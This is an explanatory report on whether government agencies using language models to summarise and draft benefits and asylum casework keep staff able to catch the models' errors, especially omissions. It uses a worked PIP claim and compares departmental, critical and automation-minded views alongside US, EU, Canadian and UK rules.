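# Do agencies that use generative AI for casework keep staff who can check its work?

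## What casework is, what language models do in it, and what checking them takes

Casework is the administrative work that a public agency does on one person's claim, application or letter, from the day it arrives to the decision and any appeal. Most of it is reading. A caseworker goes through forms, medical letters, interview notes and rules, works out which facts matter, and writes a decision with reasons. Government agencies in the United States decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026).

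Since 2023 agencies have been handing parts of this reading and writing to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can classify, summarise or write text. "Generative AI" here means the models that write text. These agencies generally say that a member of staff remains responsible for the decision. The value of that assurance depends on whether staff can find the model's mistakes. Whether the agency could still do the work if it switched the model off is a separate question.

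### One claim, from letter to decision

Anne Marsh, an invented claimant, is 57, has arthritis in one hip and walks with a stick. She claims Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British benefit that helps cover the extra costs of disability. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs PIP, and the stages below follow its *PIP assessment guide part 1*.

Marsh applies by phone and fills in a questionnaire about how her disability affects her. She writes that on most days she can walk to the corner shop with her stick, about 100 metres, but can then manage only a few steps until the afternoon. She encloses a letter from her physiotherapist. DWP scans the papers into her record. A model may then *sort* them, labelling documents by subject or picking out those that suggest someone needs urgent help. Sorting cases so that some come first is called triage. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability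 Scanner* already does this for about 25,000 scanned letters and other documents a day.

The case then goes to an assessment provider, which is a contractor. One of its health professionals, such as a nurse or physiotherapist, reviews the file, asks for more evidence if needed and, if the written evidence is still not enough, holds a consultation in person, by phone or by video. A model may *search* the file for every passage about walking, or *summarise* the consultation. The health professional then writes a report that proposes a "descriptor", a graded statement of ability that carries points, for each of twelve activities. A model may *draft* the report, and may also *recommend* the descriptors.

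A DWP case manager reviews the evidence and decides. For mobility and daily living each, eight points bring the standard rate and twelve the enhanced rate. Here too a model may summarise the bundle or draft the decision letter. If Marsh disagrees, a different case manager goes through all the evidence again, and after that she can appeal to an independent tribunal. But if both case managers rely on the same faulty summary, they will probably make the same mistake.

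These are possible uses, and DWP does not handle PIP claims in most of these ways today. In all of them, the case manager would be a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an output before it takes effect.

One sentence in such a file can determine whether a claimant gets a mobility payment. Marsh's claim is modelled on "Louise", a worked example in DWP's manual for decision-makers, *ADM Chapter P2*. A claimant meets a descriptor only if she can do the activity safely, to an acceptable standard, in a reasonable time and repeatedly, meaning as often as she would reasonably need to. Louise walks 100 metres with a stick and then cannot go more than a few steps for several hours. Distance alone would put her under the descriptor for 50 to 200 metres, worth 4 points. Because she cannot repeat the walk, the decision-maker selects the descriptor for 1 to 20 metres, worth 12. Marsh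 has no other mobility points, so without her remark about the afternoon she would get no mobility payment instead of the enhanced rate.

### How a model writes a summary, and four ways it can go wrong

A language model that receives Marsh's file first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning and position. Layers of calculation relate the tokens to one another. The model then produces a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the summary is complete. *AI Insights*, a UK government technical introduction updated in December 2025, gives roughly this account and warns that nothing guarantees the responses are correct. The summary is new text, and no step in the basic procedure checks it against each fact in the file. The mechanism doesn't imply a particular error rate, so an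 agency has to measure that for each model and each kind of document.

Four faults can follow, and they differ in how a checker would find them.

The first is an **invented fact**. The summary mentions a hip operation planned for March that appears in no document in the file. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models produce such statements because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report a case from medicine similar to Marsh's. They looked at three commercial products that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, and two of them described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations.

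An **omission** is a relevant fact that the summary leaves out, here the hours of rest after the walk.

A summary with the **wrong emphasis** misleads even though every statement in it is true. For example, it might open with "walks to the shop independently" and end with "some tiredness afterwards". Relins and Birks (2026), writing mainly about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, treat this as a basic difficulty with open-ended text, because there is no agreed standard of correctness to test it against.

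**Wrong application of the rules** can occur even when a draft includes all the facts and gives each the right emphasis. For example, a draft might record both the 100 metres and the hours of rest but still recommend 4 points without applying the "repeatedly" test.

An invented operation appears in the summary, where a checker can look for the document behind it, and anyone who knows a rule can see in the draft's reasoning that it was misapplied, but an omission leaves no trace in the text. "Walks about 100 metres with a stick, then stops to rest" reads as a complete account of Marsh's walking. It would fit equally well a claimant who needs only five minutes' rest before walking the same distance again, and who would score 4 points instead of 12. A good case manager might wonder how long the rest lasts, but could find out only by reading the questionnaire or asking Marsh.

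A second model can check the first one's work, but it often misses omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a shortened copy side by side and found them poor at listing what had been removed, a task that simple comparison methods solve. Fox and colleagues removed a known fact from some clinical notes and added or altered one in others, then asked a model to score each flawed note against the intact version. Eight versions of the checker ranked the pair correctly in 79 to 94% of cases when something had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when something was missing, where guessing would score 50%. Results improved when the checker went back to the source, first listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. Even so, the better of two such methods caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. The exact figures may change, since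 the main experiments didn't let the checking model reason at length and a model from another company did somewhat better.

Human summaries have gaps as well. The same researchers compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Their standard was strict, since a short note may properly leave things out. Still, it would be unfair to expect a model's summary to be perfect when caseworkers' summaries are not.

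### Verification capacity and manual capacity

Verification means comparing an AI output with the source documents and the rules to find errors and omissions. An agency's *verification capacity* is its supply of people with the skill, time, access to sources and authority to verify AI outputs and overrule them. This definition draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a person overseeing a system can reduce its risks only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Skill and access to sources provide the knowledge, authority provides the power, and staff need time to use them. Self-control and intentions depend more on the individual and are relevant to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion when other available information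 shows it is wrong.

All four parts have to be present together, which is easiest to see by taking them away one at a time.

Checking a draft takes skill as well as time, the full file and the power to change the award. Suppose a new case manager has everything but the skill. The claimant, in an example also from the DWP manual, cannot cook at all for one or two weeks a month because of arthritis, and needs supervision to cook in another sixteen weeks of the year because of multiple sclerosis. The model's draft gives no points, since neither limitation covers half the days. The case manager agrees, not knowing that the rules add such periods together and that the claimant should get 8 points. Knowledge like this takes years to build. Magesh and colleagues mention a Californian unemployment adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years.

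Checking also takes time. An experienced case manager might know every rule, have access to every document and be able to overrule the draft. But if the file runs to 90 pages and the office expects a decision every ten minutes, she might read only the summary.

*Access to sources.* A reviewer may have the expertise, time and authority to check a model's summary of a phone consultation, but if the agency has deleted the recording and only the summary is available, the reviewer can judge whether it is coherent but not whether it is complete. DWP's letter scanner avoids this problem for the letters it flags, because each entry on its list includes a reference to the scanned original.

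Checking also takes the authority to change a decision. A clerk reads Marsh's questionnaire, sees that the summary has dropped the hours of rest, and knows how that affects the score. The software lets the clerk leave a comment but not stop the decision, and nobody reads the comments before the letter goes out. Sterz and colleagues call such features "pseudo-options". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, similarly tests in *Meaningful human involvement* whether a person has the authority, discretion and competence to alter a decision before it is applied.

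One interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the UK public sector, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it "called out something completely different". The interviewee said that if she had not read the summary, the person might not have got the right care plan.

*Manual capacity* is the ability to do the work at the needed volume without the AI tool. An agency can have plenty of manual capacity but little capacity to check the tool's work, or the reverse. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive each week and each takes two hours by hand. Processing them all would take about 570 full-time staff. Ten specialists could recheck 175 claims a week, under 2% of the total, and within a few months they would have a fair estimate of how often the tool makes mistakes. But those ten could not run the service by hand for even a day, and their audit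 would not correct errors in the other 98% of claims. American unemployment insurance has long divided the work in a similar way, with adjudicators deciding claims and quality teams reviewing a random sample each quarter.

The reverse also happens. An agency may employ 600 clerks who can register claims, chase documents and pay simple cases by following a script, which is enough to continue payments through a long outage. But if none of them has ever weighed medical evidence, none will notice anything odd in "then stops to rest". Deskilling, in which people lose a skill through disuse or never learn it because a tool does the work they would have practised on, could erode either capacity. The number of staff needed also changes with the number of claims. When claims surged during the pandemic, the share of American unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%, so staffing that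 is adequate in an ordinary year may fall far short in a crisis.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a model flags items. Precision is the share of flagged items that should have been flagged, and recall is the share of items needing a flag that the model flagged.

Suppose 1,000 letters arrive and 50 come from people who need urgent help. The tool flags 60 letters, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Staff who check only the flagged letters will find the 20 false alarms but not the ten urgent letters the tool missed, which are among the 940 it didn't flag. A random sample of 100 unflagged letters would include about one of those ten.

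Checking recall therefore takes much more work than checking precision. The same is true of summaries, since an invented fact is like a false alarm and an omission is like a missed letter. An agency can usually raise recall by letting the tool flag more items, but staff then have more false alarms to clear. This trade-off appears in the two methods that Fox and colleagues tested for finding omissions. One caught 25% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones, while the other caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

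### Government adoption, 2023 to 2026

Individual workers began using generative AI before their agencies did. In 2023 the UK government issued its *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, which barred staff from putting personal data, and therefore case files, into public tools such as ChatGPT. It also asked anyone using a summary to consider whether it "is missing key information". A fuller framework replaced it in January 2024, with ten principles that included "meaningful human control" and a caution against using generative AI for fully automated decisions, according to Real World Data Science's *UK government sets out 10 principles for use of generative AI* (2024).

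*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) found that by March 2025, 55% of its UK public sector respondents had used generative AI at work, up from 22% in a 2023 survey. Only 36% said their organisation had adopted AI of any kind, so use had spread well ahead of formal adoption. The respondents came from an online panel and do not represent the whole workforce. Across the four regions surveyed, generative AI use was lowest in social welfare and housing, at 49%.

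Agencies were increasingly building or using their own AI tools. *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes a playbook that GDS published in February 2025 for departments building their own tools, with case studies by teams that had already done so. That November, DWP published the official record of its letter scanner, which was by then in live use. In the United States, the Social Security Administration was using AI to help flag possible errors in disability decisions. In March 2026, Magesh and colleagues described a model that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims, built with the US Department of Labor and the state of Colorado.

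In the same period, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law so that a decision counts as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. On 31 March 2026 the regulator, the ICO, opened a consultation on what "meaningful human involvement" requires in practice, with a draft of its *Automated decision-making, including profiling*.

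## Three views on whether the ability to check is being kept

The ICO is consulting on what now counts as human involvement in a decision. Ministers, unions, legal charities, academics and think tanks also disagree about how an agency's ability to check casework will change in the longer term once a model does part of the reading. Most departments that use these tools think little changes, because staff still decide. Critics expect staff to keep reviewing cases in name but lose the time and practice that made their reviews useful. A third group thinks agencies can safely stop checking every case.

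### The departments' view: the tools assist and staff decide

The Home Office has made this case most fully, because it uses two tools built on language models in asylum casework. One summarises interview transcripts. The other answers caseworkers' questions using the department's policy notes on the countries people have fled. DWP ministers make a similar argument about benefits. Together, their statements give five premises.

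1. The tool cannot decide a claim. The Home Office minister Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, called the summary tool "an aid to case working". For DWP, Western (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*, said that the department does not use AI "to replace human judgement to determine or deny a payment".
2. A member of staff decides on the whole file. Asylum decision-makers, according to Norris, are "required to read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant".
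3. Anyone who can decide a claim can also judge what a tool has written about it, and so needs little training in checking.
4. The older safeguards continue. The Home Office runs quality checks on interviews and decisions, and DWP offers a review or appeal in all its benefit processes, even where data protection law does not demand one.
5. The time saved goes to the people and cases that need it. Western (2026), in *Social Security Benefits*, said AI would help staff "get more decisions right first time" and support those who need it most. A DWP post about jobseekers, *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026), has the subtitle "Digital Where Possible, Human When Needed".

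If all five are true, staff check every claim, and there is no reason for their ability to check to fade. Western (2026), in *Department for Work and Pensions*, acknowledged that DWP automates some decisions, but said that it does not use AI for this and that claimants can ask for a human review.

Premise 3 is the weakest, and one minister has stated it almost outright. In December 2023 Lord Scriven asked what percentage of DWP staff had full training in using and assessing AI decisions. Viscount Younger replied for the department that AI does not replace human judgment and "therefore our colleagues are not currently trained" in assessing such decisions. Younger (2024) added that most AI systems are "user-friendly and intuitive". But ease of use has little to do with whether staff can check the output. A case manager may be skilled at weighing medical evidence and still have no practice at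 noticing what a fluent summary has left out. The words "walks about 100 metres with a stick, then stops to rest" would not prompt her to look for Anne Marsh's missing hours.

Ministers can cite premise 2 here, since a case manager who reads the whole questionnaire will see the hours of rest anyway. But premise 2 is hard to reconcile with the reason for having the tool. In March 2026 Norris told Parliament that staff in a trial got through transcripts faster with the summaries than a comparison group did without them. It isn't obvious how they saved time if they still read every transcript in full, and if they read less, the summaries replaced some of the reading.

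Alsherif and Deen (2026) go further in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the campaign organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, and say that caseworkers have no duty to verify the outputs against the original material. Both this and Norris's statement could be true, although they seem to conflict, because a duty to read all the evidence does not require caseworkers to compare the summary with it. Someone who has already read the summary may also go through the transcript looking for confirmation.

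The departments have a partial reply. An outline makes a long transcript easier to follow and search again, so saving time doesn't prove that anyone skipped pages. Staff have also had more training since Younger's letter. Home Office staff had to complete a general "AI for all" course in 2025, and in April 2026 Norris said that caseworkers had received "comprehensive training" on the policy search tool before its launch. He also confirmed that the tool has no standard operating procedure. Subject experts continue to test it, and caseworkers can report faults to a dedicated inbox, but the inbox collects only the faults that somebody has noticed. To find out how many go unnoticed, the department would have to give caseworkers summaries with known faults and count how many they catch.

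### The critics' view: review becomes nominal

The Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), the largest civil service union in Britain, wants employers to sign its model agreement on AI. In the agreement, PCS accepts that AI will change jobs but wants to stop staff from becoming "machine minders", a fair summary of what the second group fears. The group's argument also has five premises.

1. To find errors in a model's text, a reviewer needs time, the full file and regular practice at the work.
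2. Agencies buy the tools to save staff time, and some ministers want the saving as a smaller workforce. When Oliver Dowden was deputy prime minister, PCS quoted him as saying that "you have to have fewer civil servants doing the administrative tasks".
3. A reviewer who is short of time and practice, and who sees the model's text before the evidence, will usually accept it.
4. The reviewer's signature stays on the decision, so the reviewer gets the blame for errors that other people's choices made likely.
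5. The signature also reassures Parliament and the public, and so fewer people ask whether the agency should be using the tool at all.

Those who hold this view give different reasons for it. AFGE, a union for American federal employees, says that experienced workers are leaving the Social Security Administration. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, argues that the tools can devalue workers' skills while adding to their individual responsibility. Lawyers tend to start from the evidence in the file. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) makes the central point, quoted by the immigration law website EIN, that the two Home Office tools both "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", whereas an index would only have organised the existing text. The legal charity Public Law Project complained in 2024 that DWP's annual report described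 its safeguards for automated systems too generally for outsiders to assess them.

These groups differ on whether the tools should stay in use. PCS wants AI "to enhance jobs and not to degrade them", while Alsherif and Deen want the Home Office to suspend both its tools immediately.

### Ben Green on human oversight policies

Premises 3 and 5 draw most on the work of Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) covers 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen require that staff keep their discretion to overrule the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, to guard against rubber-stamping.

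Green then asks whether people can do what each approach expects of them. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to evade because, read literally, it allows any decision with a nominal human step. Discretion does more, but the research he reviews finds that people are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. By contrast, judges in several American jurisdictions often overruled advice to release defendants, which kept more people in jail.

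Green breaks "meaningful" input into three parts. Reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm, must understand it, and must weigh everything else that bears on the case. In most high-stakes settings they can already overrule it but, according to his evidence, they use that power badly. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust it more, even when it is wrong. Automation bias interferes with weighing everything else, and it persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

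Green finds a second flaw in the policies, which follows from the first. If human review doesn't work, a rule that requires it makes a doubtful tool look safe. He writes that such a rule allows agencies and suppliers to "have it both ways". The Austrian employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get, but called it merely a "second opinion" when critics objected.

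Green finds a related confusion in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a computed risk score in sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is only useful if it can change some sentences, and then the presence of a judge isn't enough to justify using it. The Home Office's claims that the summary saves time and that everyone still reads everything conflict in a similar but milder way.

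Premise 3 is the part of the critics' case most open to challenge, because most of this evidence concerns predictions, not summaries. A caseworker who doubts a summary can check it against the transcript, while a judge who sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend has nothing to compare it with at the time. Checking a summary is therefore easier than the task that Green's judges and police officers did badly. Green's own evidence is also mixed. He reports that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of its errors, and that people can use algorithms better when they have to commit to their own view first.

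The critics can answer that opening the transcript uses up the time the tool was meant to save, and that a caseworker must first doubt the summary, which an omission gives her no reason to do. Green also borrows a point from Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", that watching over a machine can be harder than doing the job. On balance, his evidence is a good reason not to assume that review works, but an agency can't learn from it what share of faulty summaries its own staff would miss.

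### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the problem in premise 4 after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that responsibility for a failure in a highly automated system may be "misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system's reputation.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so water drained away. Backup pipes should have replaced the water, but workers had left the pipes' valves shut after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no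 direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission recognised deeper problems at the plant, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish objects, without excusing the operators, that this story left out the managers who had put up with the clogging for weeks, the cost-cutting in valve testing, and the designers of a misleading panel.

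A caseworker with a summary is in a similar position to an operator with that panel. If the summary leaves out the hours of rest, she makes a reasonable decision on wrong information. Other people chose the model, wrote its instructions and set how many decisions she must complete each day. Outsiders would also struggle to trace the fault because the Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt behind its summary tool, according to Alsherif and Deen.

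Green describes a public-sector case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, but it was the chief and the suppliers who had put the system into use.

In benefits and asylum work, unlike in these cases, a claimant appeals against the department's decision and the department has to defend it, so the caseworker doesn't bear the legal responsibility as a driver might. She can still get a poor quality score, face a disciplinary process or have to put the case right. Departments' personnel and quality records could show how often that happens after an AI error.

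### The automation view: agencies need not check every case

The third group rejects the first two groups' belief that a person should look at each case. The clearest statement of this view is *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, and Faculty, a company that builds AI systems for public bodies and so has a commercial interest in the answer. It proposes that AI systems should work under "earned autonomy", with three stages.

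A new tool starts as a "shadow". It produces a decision and an explanation for each case, and other models check the answer for accuracy and bias. An official decides the same case in parallel but may consult the tool's suggestion. If the tool proves accurate, it becomes a "helper" and proposes decisions, which an official approves or sends for further review after reading a short explanation. If it also performs well as a helper, it becomes a "co-worker" and makes most decisions automatically. Staff manually review a random 10 per cent, and complex cases still go to people with the right expertise. Citizens may opt out of AI-enabled decisions but may then face different waiting times.

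The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), a second paper in the series, applies this to DWP. It proposes approving benefits automatically where the department can already see that someone qualifies and letting models shadow staff on harder claims.

1. The existing service is slow and often wrong. In 2024 the median PIP claim took 15 weeks, and tribunals overturned more than half of the refusals that claimants took to appeal.
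2. An agency can test a tool against its own staff before it relies on the tool.
3. Once a tool has passed, cross-checks by other models, a random sample and the claimant's right to challenge a decision will find errors at least as well as a person looking at every case.
4. The sample also keeps skills alive, because new civil servants train on it.
5. Models keep improving. "This is the least able AI will ever be", as the foreword to the joint paper puts it.

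Others would go faster. Jeffery, a recruitment executive writing on ConservativeHome in 2026, wants to halve the state's administrative overhead by 2030 and considers the question of trust in the technology settled.

Premise 5 has held up well. The joint paper was written with GPT-4-class models in mind. In late 2026 the strongest models work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. An agency that tested a summary tool in 2024 and found it inadequate should test again.

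However, these advances may not carry over to casework, for two reasons. First, agencies do not always use the strongest models. Alsherif and Deen's briefing of June 2026 lists GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, as the model behind both Home Office tools. Second, no program can confirm that a summary of Marsh's questionnaire has kept the one sentence that matters, the way software can check a mathematical proof line by line.

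### What a sample finds

The third view depends most on premise 3. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 claims a week and its tool gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. If a careful recheck takes two hours, rechecking a random tenth of the claims takes 2,000 hours a week, or about 57 full-time staff. The sample will contain about 20 of the wrong decisions. Reviewers who catch 90% of those will correct 18 and report an error rate of 1.8%, close to the true 2%, but the other 182 wrong decisions will stand.

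For slightly less money, the agency could have had someone check every claim for ten minutes, which would take about 48 staff. This would correct more errors than the sample if the reviewers caught more than 9% of them. If they caught 30%, they would correct 60 errors and miss 140, but the agency would not know about the missed errors and might well report an error rate of 0.6%.

Checking every case probably corrects more individual decisions, while a careful sample gives the agency a much better idea of how often the tool is wrong and in what way. If the same fault keeps turning up, staff can search for it and reopen the affected claims, provided the agency has kept the original documents. Sampling is slow to reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one claim in 2,000 will appear in the sample about once a fortnight, and it could be months before anyone saw a pattern. Sampling more of the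 claims where an error would do the most harm reduces this problem.

A problem with premise 3 is that sampling reduces the need for skilled reviewers but still depends on their skill. Suppose that after ten years the reviewers have done little casework of their own and catch only half of the errors in their sample. They would report an error rate of 1% instead of the true 2%, and the tool would appear to have improved. The tool's accuracy could also be overstated earlier, at the helper stage. If the agency counts an official's approval as evidence that the tool was right, automation bias will make the agency more likely to give the tool autonomy. The shadow stage is a more reliable test, but only if officials decide each case before they see the tool's suggestion.

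The other safeguards in premise 3 also have gaps. Models that check other models tend to miss omissions, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes, though the models did better when they consulted the transcript. Appeals mostly reveal errors that hurt the claimant, because a claimant who was overpaid has little reason to complain. Appeals also depend on people knowing that something went wrong, and Alsherif and Deen report that asylum applicants do not learn that the Home Office used AI in their case and cannot see the summary of their interview. Macon-Cooney and colleagues want a named official to be accountable for every decision, automated or not. If staff checked only a 10 per cent sample, that official would answer for many decisions that no person had read, which is very close to what Elish describes.

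Defenders of automation can reply that critics compare the proposal with an ideal caseworker, while real caseworkers have backlogs. The tribunal figure gives this reply some support, although it covers only refusals that people appealed. Defenders can also argue that 57 reviewers with two hours for each claim may keep their skills better than 570 clerks who approve drafts all day. This is plausible, and an agency could test it by giving both groups the same set of faulty decisions to review.

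### Green's proposal: justify the tool before adopting it

Green agrees with the critics about the problem, but he wants the agency to carry the burden of proof before it adopts a tool, rather than hire more reviewers or train them better. He calls this approach institutional oversight.

The agency would begin by writing a justification. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the agency has to consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given the stakes. Trust here means rigorous tests on the task in question and openness about how the system works. Green combines the two like this:

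| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit |

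If people will work with an algorithm, Green would also require the agency to have experimental evidence that they can oversee it. He suggests testing members of the public first, because they are quick and cheap to recruit, and then practitioners. The agency would publish its justification and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. After adoption, the agency would continue monitoring, for instance by tracking when staff overrule the tool.

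Green does not oppose automatic decisions in principle, since the bottom left of the table overlaps with the "co-worker" stage. Unlike Macon-Cooney and colleagues, he wants approval from outside the agency and wants the reviewer and the tool to be tested together. Checking whether Marsh is old enough to claim PIP needs almost no discretion, but deciding whether she can walk a distance "to an acceptable standard" needs a lot. For that decision, Green would allow a summary only if research had shown that it improved case managers' decisions.

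Part of his reasoning is out of date. He reserves discretion for people because algorithms follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to an unusual case. Language models can respond to details that nobody planned for, so the argument now has to rest more on who should answer for a judgment. The written justification could also become a formality, as the signature did. Publication is the main protection against that, and it is where practice falls furthest short. Alsherif and Deen report that by June 2026 the Home Office had published neither a data protection assessment nor an equality assessment for its two asylum tools.

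### The facts on which the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that an agency could establish about itself, such as what role it plans for its staff. DWP has told Parliament that AI "will never replace the role of our colleagues", while Macon-Cooney and colleagues see having an official approve each decision as a temporary stage that ends once the tool has been shown to work. A department's staffing plans, training budgets and contracts would show which of these it is preparing for.

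The time that checking takes matters to all three views. If comparing a summary with its transcript takes nearly as long as reading the transcript, the departments must give up either most of the time saved or most of the checking. Finding out whether the checking works requires separate tests, in which reviewers check summaries with known faults under a normal workload. Good results would greatly strengthen the departments' case and would suggest that Green's evidence about predictions doesn't apply to summaries. Poor results would support the critics, but would support the advocates of sampling only if reviewers with more time did clearly better.

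Skills and staffing should be considered together because the order in which an agency measures the tool and cuts posts affects both. An agency that measures the tool first can choose whom to keep. If it cuts posts first because it expects savings, it may lose the people who could have measured the tool. Nobody yet knows how much casework a person must do to stay good at checking it, though premise 4 of the automation view depends on an answer.

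The last question is whether an agency could go back to working without the tool. Some writers on "gradual disempowerment" ask this about human institutions in general. If staff do still read every file, an agency that switched the tool off would lose some speed and little else. Under the sampling model, an agency deliberately gives up most of its manual capacity, since 57 reviewers cannot do the work of 570. An agency might also have to stop using the tool at short notice. Open Rights Group's legal opinion concluded that both of the Home Office's asylum tools are probably unlawful, and a court that agreed could require caseworkers to manage without them.

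## What rules require of the people who check and of back-up arrangements

If a court ordered an agency to switch off a tool, the agency would need people who could do the work the tool had been doing. None of the main rules on government AI in the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia or the United Kingdom requires an agency to keep enough of these people or to keep their skills up to date. Most of these rules cover training for the staff who use the tool, but fewer cover their authority to overrule it or a plan for when it fails.

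The rules also differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are legislation, while the UK's AI Playbook is guidance. The American, Canadian and Australian rules are instructions from each central government to its own agencies, and the American one expressly creates no rights for the public.

### Whether the rules cover a summary at all

Suppose Anne Marsh's case manager reads a model's summary of Marsh's questionnaire and then makes the decision herself. In several countries, it is unclear whether the stricter rules would apply to that summary.

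US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees them. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), as the memorandum is titled, reserves the main safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects. It presumes that AI used to decide claims for critical federal benefits is high-impact, and having a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a tool. But the presumption also depends on the "principal basis" test. An agency could argue that a summary only helps an official who decides on the whole file, and if that argument succeeded, the high-impact requirements on training and oversight would not apply.

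The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It classes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. A supplier might well describe a summariser that way. But Marsh could lose the enhanced mobility payment if a summary omits her hours of rest, and on any ordinary reading that is a material influence.

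Canada's rule is broader. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so it covers a tool even when an official signs the decision.

In the UK, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. It gives people the right to receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, but only for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Act also tightly restricts such decisions when they rest on health data, as Marsh's would. DWP therefore has a strong legal reason to show that its case managers are meaningfully involved. Once it has shown that, section 80 places no further demands on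 how they work.

### Training in the tool and knowledge of the work

For high-impact uses, M-25-21 requires "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who operate the AI, so that they can interpret its output and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system. This would help a case manager who doesn't know that summaries tend to leave things out, but it would help the new case manager in the earlier cooking example much less, because someone can learn the tool well without knowing the benefit rule that made the draft wrong.

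Article 26 of the AI Act comes closer to covering both kinds of knowledge. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence can reasonably include knowledge of benefit law. Article 14, which governs system design, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias.

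Neither article binds a benefits agency yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reported. The new date for benefits systems and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many systems already in use comply.

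Canada sets training requirements by a tool's impact level, from I (little impact) to IV (very high). Under the 2023 text of its directive, level I requires no training and level II requires only documentation. At level III, staff must complete courses. At level IV, the courses must be recurring and the department must be able to verify that staff took them.

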